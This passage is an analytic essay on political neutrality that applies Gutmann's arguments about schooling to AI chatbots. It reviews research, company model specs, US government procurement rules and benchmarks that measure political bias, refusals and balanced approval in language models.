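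Gutmann's later work is more sympathetic to Corngold's concern. In the 2010 essay, she argues that schools should prepare children to choose how they will live, as well as to become equal citizens. She criticizes groups that treat children as "mere vehicles" for passing on power or culture. The town's decision is harder to defend by that standard than by her 1987 position.

She could also use her main argument against Corngold and ask what authority he has to overrule voters for the sake of autonomy, even if he is right about its value. This argument is less convincing than it was against Plato. Voters who choose a bad site for the town hall mostly have to live with the mistake themselves, but if they are wrong about sex education, they harm a girl who had no say. A liberal can therefore insist that adults owe every child a minimum that no vote may take away, without claiming that freedom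 outranks everything else. Gutmann already accepts such a minimum for citizenship. She and Corngold disagree about whether it should also include what a child needs for the rest of her life.

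## Where values enter an AI system, and how far the school argument carries over

AI companies are as deliberate as any school board in deciding how their chatbots answer questions about religion, family and politics, and many users assume the answers are neutral. But Gutmann was writing about children who are legally required to attend school, so some of her arguments may not apply to adults who use chatbots.

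### How developers make a language model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a piece of text and calculates what is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text. The model predicts each next word, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more likely. Eventually the model can continue almost any text, but it might follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good conversations and on ratings of its own answers, until it usually responds like a helpful assistant.

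Suppose a woman with a new baby asks a chatbot whether she should go back to work. The developer has already made several choices that affect the answer, even if nobody at the company thought about working mothers.

Choosing which text to collect is one way values enter an AI system. People who write a lot online are not a representative sample of humanity, and a model trained on thousands of articles about careers and few sermons about motherhood is more likely to give some answers than others. Filtering the text has similar effects, since a filter for hateful pages may also remove some strict religious ones.

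Developers also write guidelines for the model's behavior. Guidelines that favor personal choice will probably lead it to ask the woman what she wants, while ones that favored family duty might lead it to ask who would look after the baby.

People or other models then rate sample answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Raters may not interpret the guidelines as intended. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built a model to rank answers by its guidelines, and acknowledged that this model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how it interpreted them. OpenAI's example was a guideline that models should generally fulfill requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Raters might disagree about whether this covers a speech against letting women vote.

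The developer must also decide what the model will refuse to do. Hardly anyone minds if it refuses to help build a biological weapon. But if the woman's pastor asks for a sermon urging mothers to stay at home, one company may consider the request ordinary while another considers it an attack on women.

Finally, values enter through the default response, the answer a model gives when nobody has told it which perspective to take. The woman hasn't said whether she is a Mormon, a feminist or both. A typical default would list considerations on each side and say that the decision is hers. This comes close to treating the question as a matter of taste, like Ebels-Duggan's teacher describing a career in the army. Many users would call the answer neutral, but some people believe that a mother has a duty to stay at home.

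OpenAI (2025) gave a practical reason for defaults in its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models. A model could in theory work out from general principles how to discuss politics, but its behavior would then be harder to predict. Users and the businesses that build on the model can override many of the defaults, but a user who never thinks to do so gets whatever the company chose.

### Is political neutrality impossible for AI?

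In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that AI cannot achieve it in theory or in practice.

They point out that the idea of neutrality already affirms values such as tolerance and civility. This is true, and Patten accepts something similar about the neutral state. A person who despises tolerance can therefore object to any model designed to be neutral. But supporters and opponents of higher taxes can both value tolerance, so this argument doesn't show that a model must favor one of them.

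Fisher and colleagues also argue that no point between left and right is neutral, because moderate views are a political position too. Their argument counts against a model that answers every question with a compromise. It is less of a problem for a model that describes several positions on abortion without recommending any, though someone must still choose which positions to include.

Their argument about inaction is only about effects. If a model refuses to discuss a strike, its silence may help whichever side is already winning, just as a country that stays out of a war may help the stronger army. Rawls would agree that the effects are unequal but would still ask whether anyone intended them.

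They also argue that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. At most this shows that we can't be sure a model is neutral. The problem is also smaller for models than for teachers, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing only the religion mentioned. This tests for neutrality in how the model treats religions, which is the kind Patten proposed, without requiring the researcher to know anyone's intentions.

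The practical arguments are about how developers build models. Training text and human raters may be biased, sometimes on purpose. This is a more serious problem than unequal effects, because a model trained on slanted ratings may describe one side more warmly than the other. But the problem comes from current methods, and Fisher and colleagues call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research problem, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. They add that a model's wording is partly random, so a model that is even-handed on average may still give a particular user a slanted answer. That answer may mislead the user, but it doesn't show that the model favors a side.

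Fisher and colleagues concede near the end of the paper that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values like tolerance. Their title therefore claims more than their arguments establish. Like Raz, they think neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems people use.

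| Approximation | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | It may withhold useful facts, such as a minority's legal rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | Stating the current school budget can look like approval of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
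| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The answer may still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users, and comparable topics, alike | It ignores what a particular user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | It may entrench that leaning |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
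| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different leanings | They may not know what the leanings are |

Some of these have counterparts in education. Ebels-Duggan's system of schools with different outlooks is a kind of neutrality through diversity, and her Lutheran teacher, who says openly what he believes, practices output transparency. Reflective neutrality would worry Ackerman most, because a model that gives every user more of the outlook they already have does what he feared parents would do with school vouchers.

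Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations existing models used. When asked for political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99 percent of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in about 21 percent of its answers. Newer models have replaced these, but the scoring method raises a more lasting difficulty. The researchers decided in advance that questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights deserved a direct answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69 percent of them, which the researchers counted as too cautious. Most people would probably agree with the researchers about slavery, but the Declaration also covers marriage and religion, and some governments dispute parts of it. Like teachers, the researchers had to decide which moral questions to treat as closed.

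### Rawls's three senses, applied to AI

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) apply Rawls's distinctions between procedural neutrality, neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect directly to AI. Procedural neutrality roughly means that one can justify a procedure without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to neutral ones such as impartiality, so it is close to neutrality of justification. They report that Rawls thought the three could not be satisfied together.

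They compare this with a problem about fairness. Suppose a bank uses software to score borrowers. The bank may want a given score to mean the same risk for men and women. It may also want men and women who will repay to get the same average score, and likewise for those who won't. Researchers have proved that no software can meet all three standards unless its predictions are perfect or men and women default equally often.

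The comparison doesn't quite work. The bank can meet any one of its standards but not all three at once, whereas Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible by itself, as Dai and Xiao also report. His view implies that no model can have all three kinds of neutrality, but not that the other two conflict. A developer can give up equal effects and still try not to favor any view of how to live.

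Dai and Xiao recommend keeping conflicting measures instead of choosing one, because each captures something that some people mean by the word. This is sensible advice for evaluating a model, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to decide what the model will answer, since refusing a question may score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Do developers' choices show in the answers?

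*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East in late 2024. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden. They then showed the model each description in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the description portrayed the person. They repeated this in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. Earlier researchers had mostly given models political questionnaires, but rewording a question slightly can change a model's answer, and few people use chatbots that way.

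Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders than American models answering in English. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Language could explain part of this gap, because Chinese and English texts describe these people differently. But American models also differed from one another when they all answered in English. Google's Gemini was relatively favorable to people associated with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was relatively favorable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

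These differences suggest that developers' choices matter, but the study does not identify which choices, because companies disclose too little about how they build their models. Buyl and colleagues also did not measure what the creators believe. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out similar to Grok, which few people would have predicted from the companies' reputations. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so a high score may reflect generous grading as well as a warm description.

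Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". The study doesn't show this. If two models disagree, at least one isn't neutral, but a neutral position may still exist, just as there may be a correct time when two clocks disagree. Philosophers have also defined neutrality in several ways and dispute which definition matters. De Bie's claim that a model always has to choose what to emphasize is more plausible.

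Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found a mismatch between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American. Removing the mismatch would make ChatGPT more representative, but it would still favor the average American's views over everyone else's.

### Can a model change minds without trying?

*LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a paper on political conversations with models in Brazil, cites evidence that model-written messages can shift people's political attitudes about as much as human-written ones. But a model asked for a persuasive message is supposed to persuade, so it matters more to the dispute over neutrality whether models change people's minds when nobody has asked them to.

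Yujin Potter and her coauthors tested this before the 2024 American presidential election, in an experiment that Fisher and colleagues cite. They had 935 registered voters discuss the candidates with a model for five exchanges. They did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. A change of mind after one short conversation may not last until election day. As with the Chinese textbooks, part of the effect may have come from facts that were new to the participants.

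In another experiment, Fisher and coauthors gave some models a liberal or conservative slant. People who used a slanted model tended to move toward its side, even when they supported the other party. Because the researchers added the slant themselves, the experiment provides little evidence about how slanted ordinary models are. But it suggests that a slant from any source could influence users who never asked for political advice. Fisher and colleagues add that people who know about a model's bias can still be influenced by it, so labeling slanted answers may not be enough.

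### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the new version, a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

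OpenAI openly builds values into its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that five values now organize the guidance, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", which is close to what Brighouse wants from schools.

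The Spec also tries to draw a line like his between facilitating autonomy and promoting it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants puts its own judgment in place of theirs. But under the Spec, the model should also consider how the user might respond to "an opportunity to think more deliberately". For example, it can help someone who is about to send an angry email reflect on whether they will regret it.

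Few people would object to that. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. A harder case would be a young man asking for help with a letter accepting the marriage his parents have arranged. A model could simply write the letter, as he asked. Replying first with a question about whether he has had time to think would treat his parents' decision as something he ought to review, and they may think he shouldn't.

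Anthropic asks its Claude models to be more reticent. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. If a user asks for its opinion on abortion, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence mainly applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Claude should still say when the evidence is clear.

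Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. Like Gutmann, a company that tries to give its model a good character cannot claim to be free of values. But if both companies train their models as they say, they can claim something like neutrality of aim on contested questions, though they still have to decide which questions are contested.

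### How far the comparison with schools goes

Dai and Xiao mention education only in passing, and Fisher and colleagues compare AI with the press, universities and government. Neither paper discusses Gutmann's argument about schools, so applying it to AI is an analogy that has to allow for some large differences.

A model is taught by its developers and in turn teaches its users. Developers form it somewhat as adults form a child, but the usual reason for keeping a child's future open is that she will have to live it, whereas the main reason to care how a model is formed is its effect on users. Developers also have more control over a model than a ministry has over pupils, because they can test it, retrain it and test it again. Their control is still incomplete, as OpenAI's admission shows, and users may ignore the model's answers, so they may not adopt the values in its guidelines.

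Most users are adults who can argue with a chatbot, tell it to answer as a Catholic would, or switch to a competitor. The freedom to switch helps less if competitors share a slant, and Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which most models leaned liberal. It also helps less when a user's employer has chosen the model, and it doesn't help someone who doesn't notice the slant.

The other difference is scale. Pupils usually have many teachers, whose slants differ and may partly cancel out, but everyone who uses a popular model gets the same defaults. If a default changed the mind of only one user in a thousand, a model with 300 million users would move 300,000 people, probably in the same direction. De Bie also expects effects that look small in isolation to matter at this scale.

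Gutmann's claim about maximizing choice carries over least of her three. Most adult users already have the settled identity that she thought children lacked. OpenAI's 2025 Spec did refer to maximizing users' autonomy, but in the sense of their control over a tool, not the number of ways of life open to them. The counting problem does return in a smaller form, because a model that is supposed to present all reasonable views on prayer has to count Sunni and Shia Islam as either one view or two.

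Her claim that teaching cannot be neutral applies well to AI, with the same limits. Developers cannot make every conception of the good equally easy to keep, and a default can favor one without stating it, much as a school timetable does. But developers can still try not to favor any side, and can defend many of their rules without ranking ways of life.

Gutmann's objection to imposing neutrality mostly does not carry over to AI. It concerns what officials may do to other people's children, whereas a company that makes its chatbot even-handed by default forces nobody to use it. The objection does become relevant if a school makes its pupils use a particular model or a government requires every model to be neutral.

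Her question of who should have the authority to shape other people's values still applies. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec, but the company decides what to do with the replies. Voters who dislike a curriculum can replace the school board, whereas users who dislike a model's default have no vote on how it answers everyone else. They can leave, and the company may change the default if enough of them do.

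## Attempts to require and measure neutral AI

The US government buys language models for its employees and is a large enough customer to bargain over how they answer. Since July 2025 it has tried to make neutrality a condition of sale. Officials therefore had to write the term into contracts, although philosophers define it in several ways, and testers had to decide how to score it.

### From an executive order to a contract clause

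In Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Donald Trump told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

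Because of the word "intentionally", this ban covers only slant that the company meant to produce. If a company's raters happen to prefer answers that are friendly to labor unions, and the finished model turns out friendly to unions too, the company has not broken the ban as long as nobody wanted that result. It has broken the ban if managers told the raters to reward such answers, unless it discloses the slant. The order lets vendors comply by publishing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. This is close to system transparency, one of the eight approximations that Fisher and colleagues proposed. In principle a company could therefore sell the government an openly socialist model, although the demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" seems to rule that out. The order does not reconcile the two sentences.

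The order's rule would also apply to a conservative dogma, but the only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official looking for examples will therefore find only one kind. Some of Trump's complaints didn't depend on a theory of neutrality. For example, one model had inaccurately changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures.

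Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the ban on judgments that developers "intentionally encode", with its exception, but drops the reference to diversity. Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents and a way to report biased answers. For some uses they may also ask for system prompts, details of what the filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political topics. These pairs typically make the same request from two opposing sides. They show how a model behaves but not what its developer intended, which a system prompt can show.

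The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, kept both the test of aim and the exception. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, changed the wording three times.

Its first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), kept "intentionally encode" but left out the exception, so admitting to a slant would no longer have been a defense. The draft would also have let the government test models on its own benchmarks without showing the benchmarks to the company. In June 2026, a second draft said contractors must not "intentionally introduce or embed" such judgments and listed ways of doing so, including the choice of training data.

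Contractors objected that they could not prove compliance. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), called terms like "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and untestable. It added that most contractors build on another company's model and cannot guarantee that model's neutrality. The word "intentionally" would have protected them from part of this risk, since a contractor does not intend a slant introduced by someone else, but the draft also required the model to be neutral regardless of intent. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

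Civil liberties groups worried more about the government than about the contractors. The privacy organization EPIC and three other groups argued that undefined principles and government benchmarks would together let officials pressure developers to suit a particular administration's politics (EPIC, 2026). Their concern resembles the fear that an official might call parents repressive because he dislikes their beliefs.

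GSA issued its final wording around October 1, 2026, and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time.

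The GSA clause no longer includes a test of intent. An automated test can evaluate a model's answers, but not whether anyone intended them to be slanted. The word "unsolicited" preserves part of the old exception, because a speech that an official asked for is not unsolicited, but the rest is vague. Suppose an employee asks for a short history of marriage law, and the model adds that same-sex marriage was a step forward. Officials may disagree about whether that is ideology or ordinary history. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant.

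The order and the budget office's memorandum still bind agencies, regardless of what GSA's clause omits. On October 20, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with both was mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon also gave them contract templates, which each part of the department may adapt to its own purchases. The Army and the Navy could therefore set different requirements for the same model.

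These rules cover only what the government buys. Trump's order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, and a company can sell the public a version that no agency would accept. They are much milder than requiring every school to be neutral, though a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions may change the one everyone uses.

### Maximum equal approval

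A tester who cannot observe intentions has to define neutrality by the answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed letting the people who disagree judge those answers. They think a widely used AI system needs to be neutral for the same reason a mediator in a conflict does, so that both sides can trust it.

Take a question that divides people into two groups, and let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that each group gives an answer, from 0 to 1. Some answers can be set aside at once, because another answer pleases one group more and the other group at least as much. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

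$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Stray and colleagues call this maximum equal approval. Suppose four answers to a question about school vouchers receive these invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters of vouchers | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for vouchers | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Argues against vouchers | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Gives the case for each side | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | Yes |
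| Declines to answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

The refusal has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer the answer that gives each side's case. Without the frontier, a model could score as perfectly neutral by giving answers that both groups dislike equally. Of the three remaining answers, the one that gives both cases has the smallest gap, so it counts as the most neutral.

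To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered all 200 questions in their default style. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each question: one for each side, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about tradeoffs. There were 1,600 responses in total.

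The researchers then recruited 7,434 people in the United States. Each person gave an opinion on four of the issues and read one response about each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each response they read against seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers released the questions, responses and ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

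The table shows average approval across all issues. The last column shows the number of issues on which each kind of response came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
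| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Four of the five defaults pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's default pleased both groups about equally but neither very much, and it reached the frontier on only one issue. Switching GPT-5.4 from its default to the balanced format lowered its score by 0.03 among liberals and raised it by 0.08 among conservatives. Since only GPT-5.4 wrote balanced answers, the study doesn't show whether another model would have written better ones.

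Some results differed from the averages. On school vouchers and hate speech, most defaults pleased conservatives more. Readers also approved less of answers to angry questions than to neutrally worded ones, which suggests that tests using only neutrally worded questions make models look better than they are.

People's approval fell by less than 10 percent on average when they read a balanced answer instead of one that argued their own side. It fell further on some issues, by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues think these readers disliked seeing the other side included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

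"High approval" needs careful interpretation, because the balanced answers scored between 0.5 (neither agreeing nor disagreeing that one approves) and 0.75 (agreeing) on the researchers' scale. Each of the 1,600 responses had about 19 readers, so the study provides better evidence about kinds of answer than about any particular one.

### What approval leaves out

Stray and colleagues deliberately asked about values. For example, they consider it suitable to ask whether to favor carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing. They expect that seeking equal approval would push models toward the facts, because readers would object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this. It may not hold when many people on one side believe something false, since they might disapprove of a model that corrects them. The executive order's two principles would then conflict.

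The study also covers only one country and treats each issue as having two sides. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, favored certain parties when asked whom Danes should vote for. Denmark has many parties, so anyone applying the study's method there would first have to decide how many sides to count.

Stray and colleagues suggest choosing sides by counting people instead of judging ideas. If a tester wants four sides, the method guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. This is reasonable for a national debate about taxes, but it doesn't guarantee a place to the Amish or to most of the other small religious groups that have fought over schooling.

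Their definition also does not require neutrality of effect. A balanced answer may move readers toward one side and still count as neutral if people on both sides approve of it. They argue that an assistant that never changed anyone's political opinions would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

A more important limitation for the dispute about schools is that all 20 questions concern public policy. A model could score perfectly while its other answers favor one view of how to live, for example its default answer to a new mother who asks about going back to work. Researchers could use the same method to have devout and secular readers rate such answers, but this study did not.

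### Tests by companies and the press

Companies have their own tests, which Stray and colleagues criticize for covering only the American left and right and for not asking people to rate the answers.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that asks each question in five versions, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". One "liberal charged" question asks why the country is "funding racist border militarization". A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias on this test than its earlier models.

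Anthropic tests models with what it calls paired prompts. It might ask a model for one essay defending a Democratic policy and another defending the Republican alternative, then check whether both are equally thorough. In November 2025, Anthropic rated GPT-5 even-handed on 89 percent of pairs, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97 percent. A Claude model did the grading, which is a reason for caution, though a company trying to favor its own model would presumably have ranked it first. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that the company released its data so that competitors could check the results, so Stray and colleagues seem too harsh here when they call the companies' methods opaque.

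Meta focused on refusals and strong opinions. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model declined fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and hardly ever refused one side more than the other. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 scored as even-handed on only 66 percent of pairs. Both results can be correct, because a model that agrees to write an essay for each side has refused neither, even if one essay is much better.

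In June 2026, the Washington Post published a test of six models on political questions that researchers had designed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both left and right perspectives in 93 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, leaned left more often than not.

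The Post limited answers to 30 words, roughly one sentence for each side. Gemini's results show that a model can fit both sides within that limit, so the limit doesn't explain GPT-5.5's results. But most users set no such limit, and a model that starts with one side may well cover the other in its second paragraph.

Other testers have given models political quizzes meant for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer them, and treats the refusals as a safeguard that worked. OpenAI and Meta would count many such refusals as failures.

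A company called Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and checked the answers for accuracy as well as bias and choice of sources. It found that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on at least one of these. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) adds that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained at least one factual error. The 90 percent figure is alarming, but it combines three kinds of failure, so readers can't tell from it how many of the answers were biased.

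### How one answer can pass and fail

Suppose a user asks OpenAI's question about the border. The model replies that people have died trying to cross, gives a figure for the deaths, and adds that Americans disagree about whether the policy is racist. It then offers one argument for stricter enforcement and one for admitting more asylum seekers.

The Post's method would probably count this answer as balanced, because both sides appear. OpenAI's grader might still mark it down if the remark about racism seemed to dismiss the user's concern. Anthropic's method judges answers in pairs, so the same answer would become half of an uneven pair if a second user asked why the government lets criminals pour across the border and the model accepted that description without comment. Stray and colleagues would need to know what people on both sides thought of the answer. Forum AI would check the figure.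 Under the executive order, an official would have to ask whether somebody at the company had wanted the answer to favor one side.

These disagreements would remain even if every grader were perfectly accurate, because the tests put different values first.

| Test | What earns a good result | Value it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | No hidden slant that the developer intended | Honesty by developers |
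| Stray and colleagues | High and nearly equal approval from both sides | Trust among people who disagree |
| OpenAI | No dismissing, inflaming or lecturing the user | Respect for the person asking |
| Anthropic | Equally good help with opposite requests | Equal service |
| Meta | Few refusals, shared evenly between the sides | Access to answers |
| Washington Post | Left and right arguments in one answer | Exposure to both sides |
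| Political quizzes | A score near the middle, or no score | Moderation or silence |
| Forum AI | Correct facts and good sources as well as balance | Truth |

Most of these values are easy to defend, and a developer can serve several at once. But a model that drops its weaker arguments to be more accurate may lose approval on one side, and one that declines more questions to avoid taking sides will withhold information that someone needed. The GSA clause lets the government test for whatever factors it chooses. An agency that used the Post's method would have good reason to buy Gemini 3.1 Pro over GPT-5.5. An agency concerned only with intentional bias would learn almost nothing from the same scores.
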